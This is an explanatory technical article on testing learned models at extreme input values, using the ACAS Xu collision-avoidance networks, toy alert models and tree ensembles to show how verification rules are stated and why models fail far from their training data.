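# Testing learned models at extreme feature values, with aircraft collision avoidance as the main example

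## What does it mean to check a model at extreme values?

A learned model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written instructions. An extreme-value check tests whether the model makes the right decision, or leaves its decision unchanged, when a few of its inputs take extreme values and the rest stay ordinary. These checks matter most where a wrong decision can kill people. A much-studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, whose neural networks should not advise a turn when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The same checks are relevant to models that grant loans, detect malicious software or predict where the ground will slide in an earthquake.

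Such a model takes as input a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₘ). Each number is the value of one feature, such as the distance to another aircraft or an applicant's income. The model computes one or more scores from the input and uses them to reach a decision. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes the two usual ways to do this. A model with many possible decisions computes a score for each and picks the highest, taking the lowest-numbered one in a tie. A model with only two possible decisions can use a single score and a threshold. In both cases, the scores can change a lot without affecting the decision, and then a tiny further change can flip it. Below, f(x) is the model's decision on input x.

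Designers set a range of allowed values for each feature, and the model's input range is the set of all combinations of those values. Data cover this range unevenly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) notes that the inputs a network receives in operation usually make up only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Extreme values lie towards the ends of a feature's range, where examples tend to be few, and someone has to decide where "extreme" begins. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly says of robustness tests in general that the analyst chooses how to measure the gap between a normal and an abnormal input, though the measure should reflect something real.

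### Two forms of the rule

To state a check precisely, divide the features into two groups. The extreme features, whose positions in the list form a set J, are those that the check pushes to extreme values. All the others are the remaining features. Give every extreme feature an extreme range Eᵢ and every remaining feature a range Rᵢ. A required-decision rule then has this form, where ∈ reads "lies in":

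for every x: if xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ for each i in J, and xᵢ ∈ Rᵢ for each i outside J, then f(x) = c.

Here c is a decision named in advance, such as "no alert". The inputs that satisfy the "if" part make up the premise region. An input in that region is a counterexample if the model decides anything other than c, and one counterexample refutes the rule.

Software engineers have long written requirements in this form. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues describe the general pattern as a pre-condition on the input that implies a post-condition on the input and output. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) gives the example of a bank's model, which should refuse a loan to a person with no income. Income is the extreme feature, zero is its extreme range, and the applicant's other details can be anything.

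A check can also start from a decision and look for a region of inputs where the model always makes it. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) does this for networks that recognise anomalies in time series represented as histograms. It looks for limits on the histogram (minimum and maximum values at each point, weighted sums, local means) that are loose enough to admit most of the training examples but tight enough to guarantee the class. It finds such limits for one type of anomaly. A region found this way shows an engineer where the network is consistent, but it is a weaker test of the network because the network's own behaviour helped determine the region.

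Sometimes nobody can name the right decision, but there is good reason to think that the extreme features should make no difference to it. The decision-keeping rule covers this case by comparing two inputs:

for every x and x′ with xᵢ = x′ᵢ ∈ Rᵢ for each i outside J: if the extreme features have ordinary values in x and extreme values in x′, then f(x′) = f(x).

One of Bollig's sample specifications has nearly the same form. It requires the same decision for any two inputs from a stated region that agree on a chosen set of features. His example is a loan model that should ignore gender and ethnicity. His version compares all pairs in the region, while the rule above compares only an ordinary input with an extreme one. This difference has no real effect, because two extreme inputs with the same remaining features must both match the same ordinary input, and therefore each other. Chen, Liao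 and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, use related rules for features that an attacker can easily change.

Even a model that raises an alert on every input passes every decision-keeping rule, because its decision never changes. The rule becomes informative once there is separate evidence that the model's decisions at ordinary values are right. If the model gives c at ordinary values and keeps its decision as the extreme features move, then it also gives c at the extremes.

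A tester can show a breach of a required-decision rule with one run of the model, but must compare two runs to show a breach of a decision-keeping rule. Seshia and colleagues call single-run requirements trace properties and comparisons between runs hyperproperties. They add that comparisons of two runs are, in theory, not much harder to verify than ordinary requirements. In practice, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, VNN-LIB, the usual language for writing queries for network verifiers, cannot express hyperproperties without special tooling.

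### How far the remaining features may move

Neither formula specifies the ranges Rᵢ, which greatly affect the check. The tester can let the remaining features take any value in the input range. The tester can also restrict each one to a typical band, such as the middle half of its values in the data, or hold it at one fixed value, such as its median.

These three choices are nested, since the median lies inside the middle half and the middle half lies inside the full range. A rule that passes under a wider choice, with every input in the region receiving decision c, therefore also passes under any narrower one. A counterexample under a narrower choice also refutes the rule under the wider ones, so one found with the remaining features at their medians refutes it under all three.

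A small invented model makes this concrete. It watches an approaching object and has two features, the distance d and the closing speed v, which is negative when the object is moving away. In the input range v runs from −8 to 8. The model computes

s = 1 − 2d + 0.5v

and raises an alert if s is positive. The rule to check is that the model gives no alert when d is at least 2. Distance is the extreme feature and speed the remaining one. The score falls as d grows and rises as v grows, so the highest score in the premise region must occur at d = 2 and the largest permitted v.

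| Values of v in the premise region | Largest score for d of at least 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 1 − 4 + 0 = −3 | the rule holds |
| −1 to 1 | 1 − 4 + 0.5 = −2.5 | the rule holds |
| −8 to 8 | 1 − 4 + 4 = 1 | the rule fails |

The model is the same in all three rows. At d = 2 the alert comes on as soon as v exceeds 6, so a tester who keeps v between −1 and 1 will never find the fault, no matter how many inputs they try. The distance condition matters just as much. If the rule began at d = 2.5, the largest score with v up to 8 would be exactly 0, and the model would pass even with the widest range.

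Letting the remaining features take any value gives the strongest guarantee, but some researchers object to it. *Beyond Robustness* (2021), which studies classifiers built from decision trees, argues that rules over all inputs are too conservative for machine learning because they disregard how the data are distributed. It cites experiments by Chen and colleagues in which the only models that provably satisfied their stability rule were ones trained to satisfy it. Cordeiro and colleagues go further, arguing that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on an input that can never occur in normal operation.

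This seems right for combinations that are physically impossible, but much less convincing for those that are only rare. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because, as Cordeiro and colleagues also say, the region of inputs that a network will really encounter usually has no precise mathematical definition. Restricting a rule to the middle half also limits how many cases it covers. With four remaining features that vary independently, it covers only the one case in sixteen that lies in the middle half on all four.

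### When an extreme value should change the decision

In the invented model, an object at distance 0 with v = 0 scores 1 and sets off the alert. Moving it to distance 2 lowers the score to −3, which ends the alert. A warning system should respond to distance this way, but a rule requiring the decision to stay the same when distance changes would count it as a failure. Similarly, reducing the loan applicant's income to zero should turn an approval into a refusal.

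The failure in the last row of the table is open to a similar doubt. Suppose v is measured in units of distance per minute. An object at distance 2 closing at speed 1 arrives in two minutes, so not alerting is reasonable. At speed 8 it arrives in fifteen seconds, and most people would want an alert. In that case the model is right and the rule is wrong. The formula can't settle whether an alert is needed, so the reason has to come from knowledge of the domain.

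*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) makes a similar argument about the robustness requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Which input changes are critical depends on what the system is for. An instruction such as "robust to dissimilar inputs" is too vague to assess, because a model may handle varied data from its own field well and fail completely on data from another.

*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) checks a model against rules based on earthquake engineering. Lateral spreading is the sideways slide of ground during an earthquake, and engineers have screening criteria for sites where the usual causes are absent. The researchers turned criteria of this kind into rules and checked them on an explainable boosting machine, a tree-based model that adds up separate contributions from its features. The unconstrained model broke all four rules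 they tried. In one counterexample, with a distance of 2.501 km and peak ground acceleration of 0.33 g, it predicted a 54 per cent probability of spreading, although the training data contained no observed case of spreading in that region. The rule added knowledge that the data lacked, so it exposed an error that measuring accuracy on the known sites could hardly have revealed.

### Neighbouring ideas

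Most work on the reliability of neural networks concerns local robustness, which is about small changes around one input. Take a particular input x̂ and a small distance ε. The model is locally robust at x̂ if

for every x: if ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x̂),

where ‖x − x̂‖ measures how far apart the two inputs are. In the invented model the input d = 2, v = 0 has a score of −3, and a little geometry shows that no change shorter than about 1.46 can set off the alert (3 divided by √(2² + 0.5²), the steepness of the score). By this measure the input is fairly secure. The fault at v = 8 is a move of 8 away and does not come into it.

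Extreme-value checks and local robustness checks are formally similar. *SpecRepair* (2021), a paper on repairing faulty networks, describes a property as a set of inputs together with a set of acceptable outputs, and treats local robustness as the special case where the input set is a small cube around one point. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) also fits an ACAS Xu rule and standard robustness into a single scheme. The two kinds of check differ in the input region they cover. An extreme-value check may cover a very large region, with boundaries set by the meaning of the features rather than by closeness to a known example.

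*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) observes that local robustness holds or fails one input at a time, so it cannot guarantee the behavior of a network as a whole. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that a classifier on real-valued features can give every pair of inputs within ε of each other the same decision only if it gives the same decision everywhere, however small ε is. Any other classifier changes its decision at some boundary, and inputs on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close. Extreme-value checks avoid this problem because a premise region can stay away from the boundary, as it does in the invented model when v lies between −1 and 1, and because a decision-keeping rule forbids changes of decision only along the extreme features.

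Monotonicity is a related property. A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature, with everything else equal, can move the score in only one direction. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that regulation imposes such constraints in credit scoring and insurance pricing, where a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. The invented model is monotone in both features, so evaluating one corner of the premise region was enough for each row of the table. But a monotone model can still break the rule. If we replace the 1 in the formula with 10, the score still falls with distance and rises with speed, but at d = 2 and v = 0 it is 6, and the alert sounds. Similarly, the model in the earthquake study had monotone constraints on all four features but was still not guaranteed to satisfy one of the rules, because the constraints fix the direction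 of a feature's effect and not the level of the output.

Extreme value theory is less closely related to this kind of check than its name suggests. It is the branch of statistics that studies unusually large observations, such as floods, storms and insurance losses, whose probabilities are hard to estimate because there are so few of them. *Statistical learning viewpoints on extreme value analysis* (Sabourin, 2025) gives an overview. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses the theory in a robustness score called CLEVER, which estimates a safe distance around one input. The calculation is similar to the one that gave 1.46 above. It divides the winning score's lead over its rival by the greatest steepness of that lead nearby. In the invented model the steepness is the same everywhere, but in a neural network it varies from point to point, so Weng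 and colleagues sample it around the input and use extreme value theory to infer the maximum. CLEVER therefore estimates local robustness, because the steepness is extreme while the features stay close to where they started. Sabourin also covers learning from extreme inputs, which is closer to the present subject, but the aim there is good prediction outside the range of familiar data rather than compliance with a stated rule.

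This overlap of words is one reason to choose names carefully. "Extreme-value robustness" does not appear to be an established term for the check, and "extreme-value check" is a description. "Global robustness" would be more confusing because it already has several meanings. Seshia and colleagues use it for a property of all pairs of close inputs, Chen and colleagues use it for any rule that holds for every input, and in the work on anomalies in time series it refers to a region with a guaranteed class. Engineers also speak of edge cases and corner cases. In *Introducing Edge Cases*, slides from a workshop on automated driving, Kalisvaart (2021) defines an edge case as a problem that one parameter triggers and a corner case as one that needs a combination of parameters, but notes that many other definitions exist. By these definitions, the counterexample at d = 2 and v = 8 is a corner case,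 since the same speed at distance 5 causes no alert.

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the properties that people verify in neural networks into three categories. Geometric properties, such as local robustness, depend only on distances between data points. Hyper-properties, such as global robustness, require guarantees for any input, not just those close to the data. Domain-specific properties depend on what the features mean, and usually set permitted intervals for inputs and outputs. Required-decision rules are domain-specific. A decision-keeping rule is also motivated by what the features mean, but it has the form of a hyper-property. Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate domain-specific properties with ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field, whose rules came from the engineers who designed the collision avoidance software. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free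 Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, also lists the ACAS Xu rule against alerting for a distant and much slower aircraft separately from the local robustness properties.

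## What should a collision avoidance system advise when the other aircraft is distant and slow?

A collision avoidance system is an aircraft's last safeguard against a mid-air collision, after flight planning and air traffic control. It tracks nearby aircraft and recommends a manoeuvre when one becomes a threat. Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder. In their survey *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note that these systems are most active in the final minute before a possible collision.

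If the intruder is distant and slow, the obvious advice is "clear of conflict" (COC), meaning that no avoiding turn is needed. Needless alerts distract pilots and make them distrust the system. *ACAS X* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports that more than 80 per cent of alerts from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners carry, concern aircraft that are safely and intentionally separated. It quotes Michael Castle, an engineer working on the successor to TCAS, who pointed out that a system could in theory prevent every collision by alerting all the time. Designers therefore have to weigh the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an alert.

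### From TCAS to ACAS Xu

TCAS follows hand-written rules. It projects both aircraft forward in straight lines, estimates the time until their closest approach and their separation at that point, and alerts if these figures fall below set thresholds. Because even small changes to the rules have effects that are hard to predict, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) backed a new family of systems, ACAS X, which chooses its advice using a table of numerical penalties. ACAS Xa is the version meant to replace TCAS. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can advise horizontal turns as well as climbs and descents.

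In late 2025, regulators still required TCAS on large aircraft. Katz, Moss and colleagues report that ACAS Xa has a published performance standard, and that an FAA order to manufacturers covers ACAS Xa and its companion ACAS Xo. They list no such documents for ACAS Xu, so its status is less clear. They describe neural networks only as research into compressing the lookup tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) also describes the ACAS Xu logic as a set of large lookup tables.

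ACAS Xa, the version for passenger and cargo aircraft, uses a table for its logic. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* that ACAS Xu uses neural networks and was due to go into more than 30,000 passenger and cargo aircraft, but that figure isn't evidence that neural networks advise pilots today. Irfan, Julian and colleagues report in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* that the table version of ACAS sXu, a related system for small unmanned aircraft, had flown in tests and that there were plans to test a network version.

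### How ACAS Xu reaches an advisory

The horizontal part of ACAS Xu, which the neural networks imitate, uses seven inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defined these inputs and published the first rules for the networks.

| Input | Meaning | Values in the published networks |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | 0 to 60,760 ft |
| θ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
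| ψ | heading of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 ft/s |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 ft/s |
| τ | time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 s |
| a_prev | previous advisory | any of the five advisories |

An intruder at θ = 0 is dead ahead, and one at a positive θ is to the left, because angles increase counter-clockwise. The two aircraft are flying in the same direction when ψ = 0 and in opposite directions when ψ is close to π or −π. The countdown τ combines all the vertical information into one number. When it reaches 0, only horizontal distance keeps the aircraft apart.

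The five advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3, while clear of conflict leaves the ownship free to manoeuvre. The system scores each advisory and issues the one with the lowest score.

Engineers compute the costs in advance. They model the encounter as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions under uncertainty. The states are combinations of the inputs, and the actions are the advisories. Probabilities describe how the encounter may develop after each advisory, allowing for random accelerations by the intruder and delays in the pilot's response. The designers also penalize a collision much more heavily than issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

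An algorithm called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. Just before that moment, it averages the costs of each advisory's possible outcomes and records the result. One step earlier, the outcomes are states whose costs it has already calculated, so it averages those, and it repeats this step back through the whole grid. The finished table holds an expected total cost for each advisory in each state. In flight, the system looks up the costs for its current estimate of the encounter, averages them to allow for sensor error, and selects the advisory with the lowest cost. In Rosenkrans's example, not alerting had a cost of 0.8 and levelling off had a cost of 0.1, so the system advised levelling off.

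Castle's example weights help to explain why a distant intruder should usually produce no alert. He gave a near mid-air collision a value of −1, an alert −0.01 and clear of conflict a small reward of 0.0001. (A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically.) Let p be the probability of a near collision if the system doesn't alert now, and q the probability if it does. In a simplified calculation with only one alert, not alerting is worth −p + 0.0001 and alerting is worth −q − 0.01. Alerting is therefore better only if

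p − q > 0.0101.

An alert is worth giving only if it reduces the risk by at least about one percentage point. The probability p already accounts for advisories the system can give later. When the intruder is far away, waiting a few seconds adds almost nothing to the risk, so p and q are nearly equal and clear of conflict is the better advisory, even if the two aircraft are on course to meet. These weights illustrate the method and may not match those used for the ACAS Xu table.

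Reversing or strengthening an advisory carries a penalty, so the best choice can depend on what the system advised a moment earlier.

### From one table to 45 networks

The table is simple to use but very large. Irfan and colleagues give the grid for ACAS sXu, which has 20 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles, 6 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 10 values of τ and 5 previous advisories. The number of states is

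20 × 41 × 41 × 6 × 12 × 10 × 5 = 121,032,000.

Each state needs five scores of four bytes each, for a total of about 2.4 billion bytes. Katz, Barrett and colleagues put the ACAS Xu table at more than 2 GB and mention concern about whether certified aircraft hardware has enough memory for it. Long lookup times are also a problem, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*.

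Researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate the table. A single large network saved memory but took too long to run. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes splitting the table into subtables and training a small network on each, which cut the running time to that of a table lookup.

There is a separate network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ, for a total of 45. For example, N₃,₃ is the network for a previous advisory of weak right (third in the list) and a τ of 5 seconds (the third value). Each network computes five scores from the other five inputs, using six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

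Each network has 13,305 adjustable numbers: 300 in the first hidden layer, 2,550 in each of the next five and 255 in the output layer. All 45 networks together have about 600,000, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each. This is consistent with the less than 3 MB that Katz, Barrett and colleagues report.

They also call the networks an early prototype, so a proof or counterexample for one of them doesn't automatically carry over to a version of ACAS Xu that might go into service. The system is split into 45 networks, none of which takes the previous advisory or τ as an input, so a rule about every encounter with a distant, slow intruder requires 45 separate checks.

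### The rules for a distant, slow intruder

Three published rules apply to the same premise region:

ρ ≥ 55,947.691 ft, v_own ≥ 1,145 ft/s and v_int ≤ 60 ft/s.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues published Properties 1 and 2, and Wang and colleagues added Property 12 a year later.

| Rule | What it requires in this region | Networks it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Property 1 | the COC score is at most 1,500 | all 45 |
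| Property 2 | the COC score is not the highest of the five | the 36 whose previous advisory was a turn |
| Property 12 | the COC score is the lowest of the five | N₃,₃ only |

Only Property 12 requires the network to advise clear of conflict. Four invented sets of scores show the difference.

| COC | Weak left | Weak right | Strong left | Strong right | Advisory | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 12 |
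|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | COC | holds | holds | holds |
| 20 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 30 | weak right | holds | holds | fails |
| 40 | 25 | 15 | 30 | 35 | weak right | holds | fails | fails |
| 1,600 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,800 | 1,800 | COC | fails | holds | holds |

The network satisfies both of the original rules with the second set of scores, even though it advises an unnecessary turn, and breaks Property 1 with the fourth, even though its advice is right. Property 1 limits the size of the COC score, whereas the advisory depends on how all five scores compare. The limit is also high. The header of a published network file gives a mean score of about 7.5 for scaling the outputs, so a COC score almost 200 times the mean would still pass.

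Property 12 is therefore a required-decision rule, and the required decision is COC. Its extreme features are distance and the two speeds, and its remaining features are the two angles. None of the three rules restricts the angles. *SpecRepair* writes Properties 1 and 2 as sets of inputs in which each angle can be any real number. It also sets no upper limit on distance or ownship speed, though in practice the networks' input ranges impose one on each.

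Leaving the angles free is sensible, because fixing them at their means would limit the test to encounters in which the ownship is overtaking the intruder from directly behind. The network file gives a mean of 0 for both angles, which puts the intruder dead ahead and flying in the same direction as the ownship.

### Other rules for distant and near intruders

Several other published rules require COC for distant intruders, and two forbid it for nearby ones. Distances in this table are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second.

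| Rule | ρ | θ | ψ | v_own | v_int | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 6 | 12,000 to 62,000 | 0.7 to 3.141592, or −3.141592 to −0.7 | −3.141592 to −3.136592 | 100 to 1,200 | 0 to 1,200 | COC lowest |
| Property 10 | 36,000 to 60,760 | 0.7 to 3.141592 | −3.141592 to −3.131592 | 900 to 1,200 | 600 to 1,200 | COC lowest |
| Property 13 | 60,000 to 60,760 | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | −3.141592 to 3.141592 | 0 to 360 | 0 to 360 | COC lowest |
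| Property 3 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | at least 3.10 | at least 980 | at least 960 | COC not lowest |
| Property 4 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0 | at least 1,000 | 700 to 800 | COC not lowest |

Properties 6 and 10 require the intruder to be distant but don't require it to be slow. They also leave out the hardest directions, because both require the intruder to be at least 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees) away from the ownship's nose and the two aircraft to be flying in almost exactly opposite directions. Property 6 applies only to N₁,₁, where the previous advisory was COC and τ is 0, and Property 10 only to N₄,₅, where the previous advisory was strong left and τ is 20 seconds.

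Property 13, another rule from Wang and colleagues, applies to N₁,₁. Like Property 12, it covers every direction, but only when both aircraft are slow. Even flying head-on at the highest speeds the property covers, the aircraft would take at least 83 seconds to meet (60,000 divided by 720).

Properties 3 and 4 guard against the opposite fault, which is advising COC when there is a risk of collision. A network that always advised COC would satisfy every property that requires COC but would be useless for avoiding collisions. Properties 3 and 4 apply to 42 of the networks, excluding the three in which the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for at least another 60 seconds.

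In Property 4, the ownship is catching up with a slower aircraft directly ahead and will reach it in three to nine seconds. In Property 3, the aircraft are flying towards each other and will meet in less than one second, which is too late for a turn to help much, so the property is less obvious than it looks. In a simplified vertical example from Katz, Moss and colleagues, the optimal policy gives no advisory when a collision is imminent and neither climbing nor descending can prevent it.

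### Where the thresholds come from

A distance of 55,947.691 ft is a strange number for an engineer to choose, but it becomes a round number in the units that the networks use. Software scales each input before it enters a network, by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range, so that feet, radians and feet per second all end up at a similar size. The header of the network file gives a mean of 19,791.091 and a range of 60,261 for distance, so

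(55,947.691 − 19,791.091) / 60,261 = 36,156.6 / 60,261 = 0.6.

The speeds have means of 650 and 600. Dividing by the widths of their ranges, 1,100 and 1,200, gives

(1,145 − 650) / 1,100 = 0.45 and (60 − 600) / 1,200 = −0.45.

In scaled units, the premise region is a distance of at least 0.6, an ownship speed of at least 0.45 and an intruder speed of at most −0.45. The largest possible scaled distance is about 0.68, and the scaled speeds run from −0.5 to 0.5. Someone seems to have picked round numbers near the ends of these ranges and converted them back into physical units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues give no operational reason for the thresholds. The idea behind the rule may well come from aviation, but its exact boundaries appear to have been chosen for convenience, so a network that fails just inside them is not clearly worse than one that fails just outside.

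The region is also small, at about one part in 5,000 of the networks' input range. It covers the farthest 7.9 per cent of the distance range, 5 per cent of each speed range, and all angles.

### What such an encounter looks like

In metric units, the intruder is at least 17 km away and flying at no more than 18 metres per second, or about 66 km/h. The ownship is flying at at least 349 metres per second, which is slightly faster than the speed of sound at sea level. Few unmanned aircraft can fly that fast, so the rule covers a very unusual encounter.

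For most directions, "clear of conflict" is plainly the right advice. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, they can come within 500 ft of each other only when the intruder starts within about 3.5 degrees of either side of the ownship's nose, which is about one direction in fifty. The intruder's slow movement accounts for at most arcsin(60/1,145), or 3 degrees, of that angle, and the 500 ft margin adds about half a degree.

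In those remaining directions, the aircraft could meet sooner than "distant and slow" suggests. At the threshold distance, an ownship flying at 1,200 ft/s towards an intruder approaching at 60 ft/s would reach it in 44 seconds. The longest time for a direct approach anywhere in the region is 56 seconds. Both times fall within the final minute, when collision avoidance systems are most active. If τ is 60 seconds or more, the ownship will have passed the intruder before they lose vertical separation. If τ is smaller, they may lose vertical separation before the ownship has passed.

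There is a good case for waiting even with 44 seconds left. In a strong turn at 1,145 ft/s, an aircraft moves sideways by roughly 30t² ft in t seconds, so it needs only about four seconds to move 500 ft. The system could therefore keep advising clear of conflict for some time and still leave room to turn. This estimate ignores sensor errors, delays in responding and any manoeuvre by the intruder, which are all reasons to turn earlier. How much earlier depends on the probabilities and penalties used to compute the table, so a separate check is needed to establish whether the table gives clear of conflict throughout the region.

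## Why do learned models go wrong at extreme values?

A network that imitates the lookup table may not give "clear of conflict" for every distant, slow intruder, even if the table does. Most learned models have a harder task, because they learn from recorded cases, which become scarce towards the ends of each feature's range. Where data is scarce, a model's behaviour depends on how it computes its score, so neural networks and tree ensembles go wrong in different ways.

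### Few examples at the extremes

Suppose a model learns from 1,000 examples with four features, and "extreme" means the top 5 per cent of the first feature. Only 50 examples are extreme. If the features vary independently, about 6 of those 50 also have each of the other three features in the middle half of its values (50 × ½ × ½ × ½). Training reduces a model's average error, and getting all 6 wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The earthquake model had only four training sites in one of its premise regions.

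When features vary together, some combinations may be missing from the training data. Large houses usually have many rooms, so records of house sales may include plenty of large houses and plenty of two-room houses but no large house with two rooms. A model trained on these records can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the number of rooms. An extreme-value check often tests the model on such missing combinations.

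Training data can be sparse even around ordinary inputs. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, searched around 2,200 randomly chosen test points for small changes that altered a published classifier's decision. They found 258 such changes and tried to judge from the labels of nearby training examples whether each change of decision was reasonable. For 86 of them, there weren't two training examples close enough to compare.

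### Straight lines beyond the data

The score of a ReLU network bends only where one of its units switches on or off. Because the number of units is finite, a feature that keeps growing eventually passes the last bend, and from there the score follows a straight line. A network with two units is enough to show the danger. It takes the distance d to an object, computes

s = 3 − 2 × max(0, d) + 2.25 × max(0, d − 2)

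and raises an alert if s is positive. Suppose that its training examples had distances from 0 to 4, and that only objects closer than 1.5 needed an alert.

| Distance d | First unit | Second unit | Score s | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | alert |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | alert |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 | no alert |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | −0.5 | no alert |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 0.5 | alert |
| 20 | 20 | 18 | 3.5 | alert |

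The network is right on every training example. Beyond d = 2, its score rises by a quarter for each unit of distance, which does no harm up to d = 4. But the score keeps rising at the same rate, and past d = 6 the network raises an alert for every object. The usual formula for converting a score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), gives the alert a probability of 62 per cent at distance 8 and 97 per cent at distance 20.

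Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in almost all ReLU classifiers, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the network's confidence in one of the classes as close to 100 per cent as you like. This happens because a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and every class score is linear inside each region. A straight path outwards from the origin eventually enters one region and never leaves it. Unless two classes have exactly the same slopes there, the gap between the leading score and the others grows without limit. Hein and colleagues add that rescaling the final probabilities, a common way to reduce overconfidence, doesn't solve the problem.

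The theorem doesn't show whether the confident decision is wrong. A network that becomes more and more confident in "no alert" as distance grows would pass the check. The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It also doesn't apply to ACAS Xu, whose inputs also have fixed ranges.

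Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the predictions of ReLU networks start to follow straight lines almost immediately outside the training range. They trained networks on curved functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions beyond that range, along directions leading away from the origin. The lines always accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots. They extrapolated linear functions correctly, provided the training examples lay in every direction around the origin. Errors were much larger when one feature never varied or some features took only positive or only negative values.

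Missing combinations of features can also break this condition. Xu and colleagues give the example of a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A network can therefore extrapolate badly even when the true relationship is a straight line. In collision avoidance, the relationship isn't a straight line, because the risk from an intruder levels off near zero as distance grows.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class for unfamiliar inputs to the network. It proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence, and that in ReLU networks the extra class comes to dominate the original ones far from the data. This would stop the two-unit network from giving an alert near-certain probability at great distances. It wouldn't by itself satisfy a required-decision rule, because "unfamiliar" is a different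 answer from "no alert", and someone still has to decide what the system should do when the network returns it.

### Flat scores in tree ensembles

A tree ensemble has the opposite problem, because increasing a feature beyond its last threshold doesn't change the output. Each tree only compares features with fixed thresholds and ends at a stored number. Two small trees show how this can break a rule about distant objects. As in the earlier model, d is distance, v is closing speed, and a positive total sets off the alert.

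- Tree 1 gives 2 if d is less than 2, and −1 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives 1.5 if v is more than 6, and −0.5 otherwise.

| d | v | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | alert |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | no alert |
| 3 | 7 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | alert |
| 3,000 | 7 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | alert |

An object at distance 3,000 gets the same score as one at distance 3. Distance can't contribute less than −1, which isn't enough to cancel the 1.5 for high speed. In the linear model from the first section, by contrast, a large enough distance outweighs any permitted speed.

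A deeper tree could avoid the fault by testing distance first and ignoring speed for distant objects. Training doesn't favor that tree if the data contain no fast, distant objects, because the two small trees fit every example equally well. One advantage of the flat score is that an ensemble that decides correctly just past the last distance threshold also decides correctly at every greater distance, as long as the other features stay the same.

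### Errors in small regions

A very accurate model can still fail an extreme-value check. A network that was wrong everywhere in ACAS Xu's distant, slow region could still be right on 99.98 per cent of inputs spread evenly over the input range, because that region is so small.

Some errors occupy a much smaller region. Chandra and colleagues use the term "glitch" for a case where a model's output jumps one way and then back as a single feature rises slightly. For example, an admissions model might reject applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accept one with 8.65. They found a real glitch in a breast cancer model they had trained on a public data set. One of its features measures dents in the outlines of cells, and more dents usually mean a higher chance of cancer. With the other features fixed at certain values, the predicted chance dropped sharply and then rose within a tiny range of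 this feature. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. Chandra and colleagues found glitches in almost every published model they examined. Glitches also occur at ordinary values, but a test set has fewer examples to reveal them at extreme values.

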